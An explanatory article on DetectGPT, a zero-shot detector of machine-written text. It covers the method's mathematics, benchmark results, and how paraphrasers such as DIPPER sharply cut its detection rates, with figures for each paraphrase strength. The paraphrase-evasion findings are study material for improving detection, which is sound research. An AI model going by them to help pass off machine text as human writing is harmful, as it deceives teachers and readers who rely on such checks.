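# DetectGPT and the effect of paraphrasing on AI-text detection

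## How DetectGPT scores a passage

DetectGPT is a method for judging whether a particular language model generated a passage. It repeatedly rewrites small parts of the passage and checks whether the rewrites are less probable than the original under that model. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University released the method early that year and described it in *DetectGPT*, a paper for that summer's International Conference on Machine Learning. It did very well on unaltered text, but it does much worse once a second model, such as the paraphrasing system DIPPER, has reworded the passage. Researchers have since disagreed about how well this kind of detection can work.

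*Human Writer or AI?* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), traces DetectGPT to the first weeks of ChatGPT, when graduate student Alexander Khazatsky texted another, Eric Mitchell, to ask whether there was a way to tell that ChatGPT had written an essay. One familiar approach was to train a classifier on labelled examples of human and machine text. OpenAI released a new classifier that winter and reported that it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. Mitchell thought a trained classifier would need a huge amount of data to work across many subjects and languages. DetectGPT is instead a zero-shot detector, which uses the probabilities of an existing model and needs no labelled examples. It also doesn't need a watermark, a statistical pattern that a model's operator plants in the word choices during generation.

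Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the probability of the whole passage. This number is very small for anything longer than a sentence, so researchers instead add up the logarithms of the token probabilities to get the passage's log probability. It is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the passage. The source model is the model that generated the passage, and the scoring model is the one whose probabilities the detector uses. In DetectGPT's basic form they are the same model. A different scoring model can be used, but detection is then less accurate.

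Most of the results use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it useful for comparing detectors but less useful to a teacher who has to decide about one essay. The detection rate at 1% false positives is more relevant to that decision. It is the share of machine texts a detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) report that *Fast-DetectGPT*, a quicker successor to DetectGPT, catches 80% of ChatGPT text at that rate. Among 1,000 human-written essays, a 1% false-positive rate means about 10 wrongful flags, and the 9% rate of OpenAI's classifier means about 90.

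### From passage to number

DetectGPT starts by making slightly altered copies of the passage. For each copy, it hides random two-word spans until about 15% of the words are gone, then fills the gaps using T5, a language model that Google trained to fill gaps in text. The rest of the passage stays the same. DetectGPT repeats this with new random gaps, up to 100 times in the main experiments.

The code that Mitchell (2023) released with *DetectGPT* masks 15% of a passage's words, though anyone reproducing the method could misread its masking setting of 0.3 as 30%. The share is lower because the code also reserves an untouched word on each side of every two-word gap. A 200-word passage gets 15 gaps and loses 30 words.

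Next the scoring model computes the log probability of the original and of every rewrite. Subtracting the rewrites' average from the original's value gives the perturbation discrepancy:

d(x) = log p(x) − E[log p(x̃)]

Here x is the passage, x̃ is a rewrite of it, p is the probability of a text under the scoring model, and E is the average over rewrites. A large positive d means that small wording changes made the passage much less probable.

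The last step divides the drop d by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log probabilities, because a drop of ten units means little if those log probabilities routinely vary by twenty. A passage counts as machine text if the result is above a threshold. The paper's printed pseudocode appears to take an extra square root at this point, but both its prose and the released code divide by the standard deviation itself. The code also uses the average log probability per token where the formula has a sum. This hardly affects the normalised score as long as the rewrites have about as many tokens as the original, because averaging then shrinks the drop and the standard deviation by the same factor.

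In an invented example, a machine-written passage of 150 tokens has a log probability of −300, or −2 per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 14%. Its rewrites average −318, with a standard deviation of 6. The drop is 18, which divided by 6 gives a score of 3.0. A human-written passage of the same length has a log probability of −420, and its rewrites average −423 with the same standard deviation. The drop is 3, so the score is 0.5. Any threshold between 0.5 and 3.0 separates the two passages.

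### Peaks and high ground

An older zero-shot test would also have separated that pair. It uses only the passage's raw log probability, usually averaged over the tokens, and treats a high value as a sign of machine authorship. The machine passage's −300 is higher than the other passage's −420, so the test can separate them without any rewriting. Mitchell correctly told Stanford HAI that this test "does much better than random guessing", but that comparison also suggests its limits.

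Raw probability depends heavily on a passage's subject. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the same model generates 150 tokens on an obscure river system, full of rare place names. The log probability is −450, lower than the human passage's −420, so the raw test wrongly ranks the human passage as more likely to be machine-written. Yet if the rewrites average −468 with a deviation of 6, the DetectGPT score is 3.0 again. The place names lower the log probability of both the original and the rewrites, so subtracting the rewrites' average from the original's value removes most of their effect.

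Mitchell's intuition was that machine text sits at local peaks in a model's probability because even powerful models have small, arbitrary biases toward one phrasing of an idea over another. Text generated by a model reflects those biases, so almost any rewording lowers the probability that the same model assigns to it. A human author chooses words without access to those biases, so rewording human text should raise the probability about as often as it lowers it.

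Mitchell and colleagues expressed this intuition mathematically as curvature, hence the word in the paper's subtitle. Their argument treats a passage x as if it were a point in continuous space, with f(x) defined as log p(x). The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of f at that point, and it describes how f bends in each direction. Its trace, tr(H), is the sum of its diagonal entries. Near a peak, f bends downward and the trace is negative.

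Computing H directly for a large model would be impractical, but two standard approximations get around it. Hutchinson's trace estimator turns the trace into an average over random directions z. If z has mean zero and an identity covariance matrix, then tr(H) = E[zᵀHz]. A finite difference then estimates each zᵀHz from three values of f, using a step of size one:

zᵀHz ≈ f(x + z) + f(x − z) − 2f(x)

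If z and −z are equally likely, then f(x + z) and f(x − z) have the same average. The trace is therefore roughly 2E[f(x + z)] − 2f(x), and rearranging gives

−tr(H)/2 ≈ f(x) − E[f(x + z)]

Replacing x + z with a T5 rewrite turns the right-hand side into the perturbation discrepancy. A one-dimensional example shows that the two sides of the equation agree. The function f(x) = −x² has second derivative −2 at its peak, so the left side equals 1. Moving one unit from the peak in either direction lowers f by 1, so the right side also equals 1.

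Text satisfies almost none of the derivation's conditions. It is discrete, so there is no passage halfway between "the doctor left" and "the physician left", and no derivative to take. The derivation also assumes symmetric noise, where each random step z has an equal and opposite step −z, and averaging over both cancels the slope of f and leaves only the curvature. T5's edits are not symmetric, because replacing "doctor" with "physician" has no opposite. T5 also picks words that are plausible in context, which probably pulls the rewrites toward common phrasing, so some of what DetectGPT measures may be slope.

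The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives a more cautious version of the mathematics. It uses a second-order Taylor expansion in which the covariance of the edits multiplies the Hessian, so the score reflects curvature only along the directions the edits take. This closes one gap in the argument but doesn't solve the slope problem. The expansion omits the slope term, which is safe only if the edits average to zero.

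DetectGPT replaces 15% of a passage's words, which is a sizeable change. In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) tested how much the size of this change matters. They varied the share of words masked while models of several sizes scored their own output. AUROC rose fairly steadily as the share fell from 90% to 2%, then dropped at 1%, probably because some of T5's rewrites restored the original words. They also varied the model that fills the gaps, from a T5 with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is the usual measure of its size) down to one with 60 million. The small T5 made clumsy substitutions that lowered the probability of human and machine text alike. The largest average discrepancies rose from about 0.2 to 0.6 for both, and the two became harder to tell apart.

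These experiments support the intuition better than the formula. Nearby rewrites work better than distant ones, as they should if machine text sits near a local peak. But the curvature of the scoring model at a given passage depends only on that model and that passage, so it cannot triple when a worse model fills the gaps. Mireshghallah and colleagues call the score an approximate estimate of local optimality, which seems about right, and keep the word "curvature" only out of convention.

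Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, interpret the score without geometry. They start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which the most powerful test between two fully specified hypotheses, for a fixed rate of false alarms, uses the ratio of the data's probability under each. The ideal detector would therefore divide the passage's probability under the model by its probability in human writing. Nobody has the distribution of human writing, so every detector needs a substitute. On this account, DetectGPT uses the average probability of the rewrites. Averaging over many ways to put the same content reduces the effect of the model's quirks of phrasing, which leaves a rough estimate of how probable the content would be from a person.

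Interpreting the score as a likelihood ratio requires no derivatives or tiny steps. It can also account for the masking results, since a rewrite that replaces 90% of the words no longer has the same content. But the interpretation fits DetectGPT only loosely. DetectGPT averages log probabilities, while the substitute that Koike and colleagues describe averages probabilities, and the two can differ a lot when the rewrites vary. They also note that the substitute improves on the model's own probability only under DetectGPT's original assumption that rephrasing lowers the log probability of machine text more than that of human text. That assumption has to be tested empirically.

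### How well it worked in 2023

Mitchell and colleagues tested DetectGPT on human-written news articles from the XSum dataset, Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD, and amateur fiction from WritingPrompts. For each human passage, a source model received the first 30 tokens and wrote a continuation. The released code stops the continuation at 200 tokens in total and trims both passages to the same number of words, so that length can't be used to tell them apart. Each test used 500 samples, although the scripts for Wikipedia text set the number at 312. The five source models ranged from GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, to GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, and each model scored its own text.

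DetectGPT had the best AUROC of the zero-shot methods in fourteen of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset. Its headline result was 0.95 on news text from GPT-NeoX, compared with 0.81 for the next best method. On Wikipedia text from the same model, its AUROC was only 0.79, which means that in about one in five random pairs of a human and a machine passage, it gave the human passage the higher score. These tests gave DetectGPT full access to the source model and included no attempt to evade detection.

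Bao and colleagues later reran the comparison on the same three datasets. Their averages across the datasets, in AUROC, were as follows.

| Method | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | OPT (2.7B) | GPT-Neo (2.7B) | GPT-J (6B) | GPT-NeoX (20B) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Raw log probability | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Log-rank | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
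| DetectGPT | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Entropy measures how spread out the model's predictions are at each position, and on its own it is useless here. Log-rank measures how high each actual token ranked among the model's candidates. DetectGPT beats entropy, log-rank and raw log probability for every source model, which is good independent support for the 2023 result. Every method does worse on the larger models except entropy, which was already useless. Between GPT-2 XL and GPT-NeoX, performance falls by about 0.12 for raw log probability and about 0.10 for DetectGPT. Comparing a passage with its neighbours evidently helps at every model size in the table, but it does not prevent this decline.

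An AUROC of 0.95 means that DetectGPT scores a randomly chosen machine-written passage above a randomly chosen human-written one about 95% of the time. It does not mean that the tool "accurately identifies authorship 95% of the time", as Stanford HAI wrote. The share of single passages it classifies correctly depends on the threshold and on how much of the incoming text is machine-written.

The advantage over raw log probability is not guaranteed. *Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026) includes a comparison on newer benchmarks in which raw log probability averages an AUROC of 0.746 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.712. This comparison tests DetectGPT's successor rather than DetectGPT, in one setting among several, so it does not overturn the 2023 table. Raw probability also has problems with recent models. Perplexity is an inverted form of average log probability, so predictable text has low perplexity,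 which older detectors took as a sign of machine writing. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found that the direction of this signal is now counter-intuitive.

DetectGPT's creators also compared it with two trained detectors that OpenAI had built on the language model RoBERTa to recognise GPT-2 output. Those detectors did well on English news, but they did poorly on answers to biomedical questions from the PubMedQA dataset and failed completely on German news. DetectGPT worked on all three with no adjustment except a change of models.

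According to Mitchell's scripts, the English and German tests used mGPT, a multilingual model, with a multilingual T5 to fill the gaps. The PubMed test used PubMedGPT, a model for biomedical text. In each test, DetectGPT scored the passages with the same model that had generated them, while the trained detectors had not been built for that generator, or sometimes for the language. The comparison therefore fairly shows how poorly a trained detector can perform outside its training data, but it is less fair as a contest, because a user who always knew the source model would already have most of the answer. Mitchell was reluctant to compare DetectGPT's figures with those of OpenAI's newer classifier because there was no standard dataset for doing so.

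### The price of a hundred rewrites

This method takes a lot of computing: with 100 rewrites, a single verdict requires 100 rounds of gap-filling and 101 scorings. The model can't rescore only the words that changed, because each token's probability depends on everything before it. If a rewrite changes the fourth word, the model has to recompute the probability of every later word.

Bao and colleagues timed DetectGPT on news text from the five source models, using one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. It took 79,113 seconds, or about 22 hours. If each of the five runs covered 500 human and 500 machine passages, that comes to roughly 16 seconds per passage. This is fast enough to check one suspicious essay, but far too slow for a platform that wants to screen everything its users post.

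In its developers' tests, Fast-DetectGPT finished the same job as DetectGPT in 233 seconds. At each position in the passage, it compares the actual token's log probability with those of the alternatives the model could have chosen. One pass through the model provides all of these numbers, so the method doesn't need to rewrite the passage and score each new version. The average AUROC across the five source models also rose, from 0.96 to 0.99. Later detectors have tended to build on Fast-DetectGPT. *FIBER* (November 2026), which combines evidence from several detectors, uses the Fast-DetectGPT score as its main signal.

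## Why paraphrasing defeats the score

Nearly all of these results come from machine text exactly as the source model produced it, but people who want to pass such text off as their own may change it first. DetectGPT still works fairly well after light editing, which replaces some words or phrases and leaves the rest unchanged. It works badly after paraphrasing, in which a second model rewrites the whole passage, keeping the meaning but changing the wording.

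### Replacing a quarter of the words

To simulate a person revising a model's draft, Mitchell and colleagues took machine-written news articles, hid random five-word spans and had T5 fill the gaps until it had written a chosen share of the text. DetectGPT's AUROC fell gradually as that share grew, but it stayed above 0.8 with nearly a quarter of the text replaced. DetectGPT was also the most accurate of the tested methods at every level of revision.

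The experiment that the DetectGPT paper presents as a test of paraphrased text replaces only a quarter of the words, leaving the rest exactly as the source model wrote them, in the same order. This reasonably approximates someone touching up a draft, although T5 can't see the words it replaces and so probably changes the meaning more than a careful editor would. It is weak evidence of how well DetectGPT handles a tool that rewords every sentence. Two other research groups tested this kind of rewording within months of DetectGPT's release, and the final version of the DetectGPT paper acknowledges that both found paraphrasing an effective way to evade detection.

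### What DIPPER did to the detection rate

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) built DIPPER, a paraphraser with 11 billion parameters, to test how well detectors work on paraphrased text. The name is short for "discourse paraphraser", because it works on whole paragraphs. Most earlier paraphrasers rewrote one sentence at a time without using the surrounding text.

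DIPPER's training data came from novels with more than one English translation. Two translators of the same French paragraph will use different words and may divide the sentences differently, so their versions are paraphrases of each other. Krishna and colleagues matched up the sentences in each pair, shuffled the sentences on one side, and measured how much the two sides differed in vocabulary and in order. They then trained a version of T5 on 6.3 million such pairs to turn the shuffled side into the other, given those two measurements. DIPPER therefore has one setting for word change and another for reordering. A word-change setting of 20 alters roughly 20% of the vocabulary.

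The experiment most relevant to DetectGPT's original results used GPT-2 XL to continue two-sentence openings from Wikipedia and to write long answers to questions. DIPPER paraphrased each 300-token output once. The researchers then trimmed the original, the paraphrase and a human-written text for the same prompt to the same number of words. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the human texts, a rate they thought was probably still too high for practical use. DetectGPT's detection rates were as follows.

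| DIPPER setting | Detected, Wikipedia prompts | Detected, long answers | Meaning kept, Wikipedia prompts | Meaning kept, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No paraphrasing | 70.3% | 74.9% | – | – |
| Word change 20 | 28.7% | 45.7% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Word change 40 | 15.4% | 28.0% | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| Word change 60 | 8.7% | 15.8% | 96.9% | 97.5% |
| Word change 60, reordering 60 | 4.6% | 7.6% | 94.3% | 96.2% |

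The mildest paraphrasing setting removed more than half of DetectGPT's detections on Wikipedia prompts. At the strongest setting, DetectGPT caught 4.6% of the machine texts, not far above the 1% of human texts that it flagged by mistake. OpenAI's classifier caught far fewer texts than DetectGPT before paraphrasing, 21.6% on the same prompts, but it still caught 14.8% at the strongest setting, about three times DetectGPT's rate. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy, but the classifier's smaller drop suggests that paraphrasing is especially damaging to DetectGPT's kind of score.

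A paraphrase that changed the meaning would prove little, so Krishna and colleagues also measured similarity with P-SP, a model that converts each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. On average, random pairs of paragraphs from the same novel scored 0.09, and pairs of human translations of the same paragraph scored 0.76. In the table, a paraphrase counts as keeping the meaning if it scored above 0.76, so DIPPER's paraphrases were usually at least as close to the original as two human translations typically are to each other. Human raters also judged that DIPPER largely preserved the meaning.

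This is a sensible standard for fiction but a loose one for factual writing. P-SP averages over the words of a text, so it would probably miss a swapped name or a wrong date in a long passage. Krishna and colleagues also found that the paraphrases followed on from the prompt less well than the originals did. A student or a propagandist might accept that drop in quality, and the reworded text still says roughly what the original said.

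Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, weakened DetectGPT with a paraphraser of 222 million parameters, about a fiftieth of DIPPER's size. They had GPT-2 Medium write 1,000 news passages, then used the paraphraser to reword them sentence by sentence. DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where 50% is equivalent to guessing.

The paper's introduction gives an AUROC of 25.2% for DetectGPT after the attack, most likely from a harsher condition in which the attacker could check ten paraphrases of each passage against the detector. An AUROC of 25.2% means that the machine text scored as more human than the human text in about three out of four pairs. Choosing among paraphrases by their detector scores could easily produce that, whereas a single paraphrase made without reference to the detector should bring the result closer to 50%. Sadasivan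 and colleagues also studied recursive paraphrasing, in which a model paraphrases its own paraphrases several times, but the fall to 59.8% took only one round.

### Off the peak

The invented example from the previous section shows how this can happen. The machine passage had a log probability of −300 and its rewrites averaged −318, which gave a score of 3.0. Suppose a second model paraphrases the passage, and the source model gives the paraphrase a log probability of −345. DetectGPT then rewrites the paraphrase, and the new rewrites average −348. If the standard deviation is still 6, the score is 3 divided by 6, or 0.5, which is the same as the human passage's score.

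The paraphrase's log probability of −345 is still well above the human passage's −420, so a test of raw log probability could separate the two. But the paraphrase is no longer much more probable than slightly reworded versions of itself. The original was, because its wording followed the source model's own small biases. The paraphraser's different biases led to different words, so the result is no longer a sample from the source model. It is more like one of the lower-probability rewrites to which DetectGPT compared the original. When T5 changes a few of its words, some changes raise its log probability under the source model and others lower it, and they largely cancel out.

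The cancellation may be more complete when T5 generated the original phrase, because DetectGPT also uses T5 to replace it. Both phrases are then T5's output for the same gap, so there is no reason to expect the source model to assign a higher probability to the original. DIPPER is a retrained version of T5, so the same may be partly true of its phrases, though this is a guess.

The argument applies more closely to the light-editing test, where T5 itself wrote the edits. If T5 replaced a quarter of the invented passage, that quarter should contribute little to the drop in log probability, while the rest contributes as before. The drop shrinks from 18 to about 13.5, and the score falls from 3.0 to about 2.25. The lower score is weaker evidence, but it is still far above the human passage's 0.5.

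The likelihood-ratio interpretation from Koike and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion. The ratio compares only two possible authors, the source model and a person. The wording of a paraphrase comes from a third author, the paraphraser, so the test won't necessarily classify it as machine-written.

All of this is inferred from how the score works. Krishna and colleagues say only, more generally, that paraphrasing alters the statistical properties that detectors look for. Their results fit the more specific explanation, because detection falls step by step as DIPPER changes more words, and it falls less for OpenAI's classifier, which learned from labelled examples and does not measure whether a passage is a peak for one particular model.

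*Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) gives more direct evidence from an October 2026 experiment on Fast-DetectGPT, whose score measures something close to DetectGPT's. Shill and Nandi tested whether paraphrasing every document before scoring it could defend a detector, and found that it could not. They generated five paraphrases of each of 100 machine-written and 100 human-written documents. Paraphrasing lowered the average score of the machine text from 4.56 to −0.50 and that of the human text from −0.24 to −1.68, so the gap between them shrank from 4.80 to 1.18.

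Most of the signal disappeared, as the explanation predicts. But after paraphrasing, the score still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.81, down from 0.95, so rewording did not remove every trace of the original author. The human text's score also fell, which moving text off a probability peak doesn't explain alone.

### What AUROC can hide

In 2023 tests, DetectGPT kept an AUROC above 0.8 when T5 replaced nearly a quarter of a passage, but it lost more than half of its detections on Wikipedia prompts when DIPPER changed about a fifth of the vocabulary. The two tests used different measures, which could account for much of the contrast. They also used different texts, and DIPPER can change a sentence's structure as well as its words.

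AUROC takes every possible threshold into account, including many that no school would use because they would flag a large share of honest students. A threshold at 1% false positives depends only on the few human texts with the highest scores. Suppose a detector scores 100 human texts and 100 machine texts. Every machine text scores 2. Of the human texts, 98 score below 1, one scores 3.1 and one scores 3.5. A random machine text outscores a random human text 98% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.98. But to flag no more than one of the 100 human texts, the threshold has to be at least 3.1, and then the detector catches no machine text.

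Real scores show a milder form of the same problem. A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 can have either a high or a very low detection rate at a strict threshold. Krishna and colleagues chose a fixed false-positive rate for this reason, and the revision test on DetectGPT would have been more informative with one. The test shows that lightly edited machine text still tends to score higher than human text, but not how much of it a cautious user would catch.

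### One pass of DIPPER in 2026

Shill and Nandi found that the two measures can even move in opposite directions. They tested nine detectors on RAID, a public collection of human text and text from eleven models. Three of the detectors were versions of Fast-DetectGPT with different scoring models, but none was the original DetectGPT. The sample had 720 machine-written and 1,440 human-written documents, spread evenly over eight subject areas. They set each threshold on half of the unaltered human documents, so that it flagged 1% of them, and measured everything on the other half.

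After DIPPER paraphrased the machine text once, AUROC rose for five of the nine detectors, but the detection rate at 1% false positives fell for all nine. For Binoculars, a zero-shot detector that compares the predictions of two related models, AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935 while the detection rate fell from 0.74 to 0.68. The uncertainty range for that drop is about 1 to 13 percentage points.

Shill and Nandi explain the split between AUROC and the detection rate by saying that DIPPER leaves its own signature and makes the scores of machine texts more uniform. Some RAID models write text that detectors can hardly distinguish from human writing. DIPPER probably raises the scores of those texts, because its wording is easier to recognise, and lowers the scores of the texts that were easiest to catch. AUROC increases when any machine text rises past ordinary human scores, but the detection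 rate counts only texts above the strict threshold, and there are fewer of those after paraphrasing.

They conclude that paraphrasing with DIPPER "no longer evades most detectors". This is fair for Binoculars, and for Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 XL as its scoring model, which went from 0.58 to 0.53, but it overstates how well some other detectors hold up. Lastde, which treats the sequence of token probabilities as a time series, fell from 0.41 to 0.18. Raw log probability, which could still detect the paraphrase in the invented example, fell from 0.21 to 0.06 on real text. These results also don't show that the original DetectGPT would now withstand DIPPER, because the collection and the source models differ from those in the 2023 test, and the strength of the paraphrasing probably does too.

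DIPPER is also a fairly weak attack by now, but paraphrasers built to evade detection still work. Shportko and Verbitsky (2025), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, found that one commercial product reduced Binoculars' F1 score, which combines missed machine texts and wrongful flags, from 0.750 to 0.553.

Shill and Nandi's main argument is that robustness tests should paraphrase the human text as well as the machine text. These tests usually compare altered machine text with untouched human text, but people also run their own writing through grammar checkers and rewording tools. If a detector gives paraphrased machine text a high score, it may be responding to the paraphraser, in which case it will give paraphrased human text a high score too. The usual test can't reveal this, so Shill and Nandi paraphrased both. The results for the five detectors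 whose AUROC had seemed to improve were as follows.

| Detector | AUROC, nothing paraphrased | AUROC, machine text paraphrased | AUROC, both paraphrased | Paraphrased human text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 20% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 15% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 7% |
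| RoBERTa classifier | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 7% |

Every gain disappears once the human text has been through the same paraphraser, and all five detectors end up below where they started, although the drop for the GPT-2 XL version is not statistically significant. The last column uses thresholds that flag about 1% of unaltered human text. At those thresholds, if students wrote 1,000 essays themselves and then put them through DIPPER, Binoculars would flag about 140, compared with about 10 without paraphrasing.

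Whether those extra flags are mistakes depends on the rule a school wants to enforce. Shill and Nandi count them as false accusations, which is right if the question is who wrote the essay. If the school forbids machine-generated wording, many of the flags are arguably correct, because a model chose the words.

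## Source models and the theoretical limit of detection

DetectGPT can also miss text that nobody has paraphrased. This may happen because the user doesn't know the source model, so the detector relies on another model's probabilities. A better scoring model can fix that problem. It can't help if the source model's text is so similar to human writing that no detector could reliably tell them apart.

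### Scoring with a different model

Mitchell and colleagues tested how well DetectGPT works when the model scoring a text is not the one that generated it. They used GPT-2, GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Each model generated text and scored the output of all three, which made nine pairs. Averaged over news, Wikipedia text and fiction, DetectGPT's AUROC was higher when a model scored its own output than when a different model scored it. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo also had higher average AUROCs as scorers across the three source models than GPT-J, the largest model.

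Mireshghallah and colleagues ran a much larger version of this test and also found that smaller models are often better at scoring text whose source is unknown. The reason is uncertain, but it may be that a large model has learned so many ways of writing that it also gives a high probability to much human text, while a small one mostly favours the common phrasing that language models share.

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars are designed to work without the source model. When the source is unknown, Fast-DetectGPT uses one stand-in model to supply likely alternatives to each token and another to score them. Binoculars also uses two stand-in models. It divides the passage's average negative log probability under one of them by the cross-entropy between the two models' predictions, which measures how improbable one model's likely next tokens are under the other. The division corrects for unusual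 subjects, much as DetectGPT's rewrites do. Binoculars treats a low ratio as a sign of machine writing.

Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT both assume that the source model writes much as the stand-in models would. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both methods with the same pair of 7-billion-parameter Falcon models. On HART, which contains text from six models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both had an AUROC of about 91%. On GEN, which contains text from eight open models in the Gemma, Qwen, GPT-OSS and Llama families, Binoculars had an AUROC of 46% and Fast-DetectGPT 47%, slightly worse than guessing. Neither collection contains text from Falcon, so not having the source model can't explain the difference by itself.

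Fast-DetectGPT still performed poorly on GEN with a smaller scoring model. When Tang and colleagues used a single model for both of the detector's roles, the AUROC was 26% with GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) and 46% with Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The advantage of small scorers in the 2023 tests may not extend to newer source models.

### Larger source models

DetectGPT was also tested on two models with 175 billion parameters, OpenAI's GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 Jumbo. Both companies' interfaces returned probabilities for submitted text, so each model could score its own output. With 150 examples from each of three datasets, DetectGPT's average AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.69 for raw log probability and 0.82 for the better of OpenAI's two RoBERTa detectors. On news text it scored 0.84 for both models, down from 0.95 for GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, even though it used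 the source model's own probabilities.

Krishna and colleagues reported a much steeper decline. The table gives detection rates at 1% false positives on text that DIPPER had not paraphrased.

| Source model | DetectGPT, Wikipedia prompts | DetectGPT, long answers | OpenAI classifier, Wikipedia prompts | OpenAI classifier, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 70.3% | 74.9% | 21.6% | 59.2% |
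| OPT (13B) | 14.3% | 29.8% | 11.3% | 33.5% |
| GPT-3.5 (175B) | 0–2% | 0–1% | 30.0% | 40.5% |

The GPT-3.5 figures for DetectGPT are ranges because the paper's tables differ slightly. Krishna and colleagues also tried a much looser threshold, which wrongly flagged 20% of human texts. DetectGPT then caught 67% of GPT-3.5's long answers but only 26.5% of its text from Wikipedia prompts. Random guessing with the same false positive rate would catch 20%.

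The description of the experiment doesn't name the model that did the scoring, so it is unclear whether this decline reflects the size of the source models. An appendix calls DetectGPT "model-specific", which suggests but doesn't confirm that each source model scored its own text. If GPT-2 XL scored everything, the mismatch between the scoring model and the source models could explain most of the drop.

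Model size could also explain much of it. In the original DetectGPT tests, where every model scored its own output, AUROC on Wikipedia text fell from 0.99 for GPT-2 XL to 0.79 for GPT-NeoX. An AUROC of 0.79 could still mean a very low detection rate at a strict threshold. The sampling method is a less likely cause, because Krishna and colleagues sampled only from OPT's more probable tokens, and this kind of sampling made detection slightly easier in the DetectGPT tests.

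OpenAI's classifier offers a partial check because it did not use the source model's probabilities. It caught only about half as much text from OPT as from GPT-2 XL, so OPT's text was probably harder to recognise in itself. On Wikipedia prompts, however, the classifier caught more text from GPT-3.5 than from either smaller model, while DetectGPT caught almost none of GPT-3.5's text. GPT-3.5's writing therefore differed from human writing in ways that a detector could use.

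*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* reports in its appendix that a simple threshold on log probability caught 99.2% of unparaphrased news text from Llama-2-13B at a 1% false positive rate. Four variants of DetectGPT caught between 4.8% and 61.2%. They apparently used only one or ten rewrites per passage instead of the usual hundred, which puts DetectGPT at a disadvantage. Still, the results show that a detector can miss most of a model's output even when that output is almost perfectly distinguishable from human text.

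### When human text looks more like machine text

A detector can also fail by ranking texts backwards, scoring human writing as more machine-like than a model's. The GEN dataset pairs each human text with a model's response to the same prompt, with about 250 pairs per model, drawn from scientific papers, Reddit, stories, how-to guides and Wikipedia. Tang and colleagues ran the raw log probability test on GEN, with Falcon-7B as the scoring model. The AUROC was 78.34% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, but only 2.84% for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

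On the smaller model, the human text was more probable in about 97 out of 100 random pairs, the opposite of what the test assumes. Reversing the rule would have raised the AUROC to 97.16%, but someone who doesn't know the source model has no obvious way to tell when to reverse it. Fast-DetectGPT had a milder version of the same problem, with an AUROC of 26% on the smaller model and 86% on the larger.

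Tang and colleagues' own detector, Context Perturbation Discrepancy (CPD), did much better with a fixed rule. It scores each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the token just before it. It measures whether the longer context raised the token's probability by more than the scoring model would predict. With Falcon-7B again as the scoring model, CPD had an AUROC of 78% on GPT-OSS-20B and about 95% or more on each of the other seven models.

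*Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also found that the type of training a source model has had can greatly affect whether detectors flag its text. A base model has learned only to continue text, most of it written by people. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The researchers compared versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B from before and after this further training. They gave each version the first sentence of 256 human-written and 256 machine-written passages to continue, then submitted only the continuations to two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram.

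When a human wrote the opening sentence, GPTZero gave text from the base version of Llama an average 96.7% probability of being human, and Pangram gave it 98.8%. For the chat-trained version, the figures were 30.3% and 17.1%. The gaps were similar for Qwen and for machine-written opening sentences. Xu and colleagues then trained the chat-trained models further on ordinary educational web pages. This reversed much of the drop in the detectors' human probabilities, so the detectors seem to respond largely to traces of chat training.

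GPTZero and Pangram are trained classifiers, so these results don't carry over directly to DetectGPT. The five source models in DetectGPT's main tests were all base models, and it detected their text well when it used probabilities from the model that generated the text. Some detectors can therefore identify base-model text even when others classify it as human.

### The total variation bound

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that a more basic limit applies to every detector. The distance between human and machine text limits the AUROC a detector can reach, and detection becomes harder as models improve and that distance shrinks.

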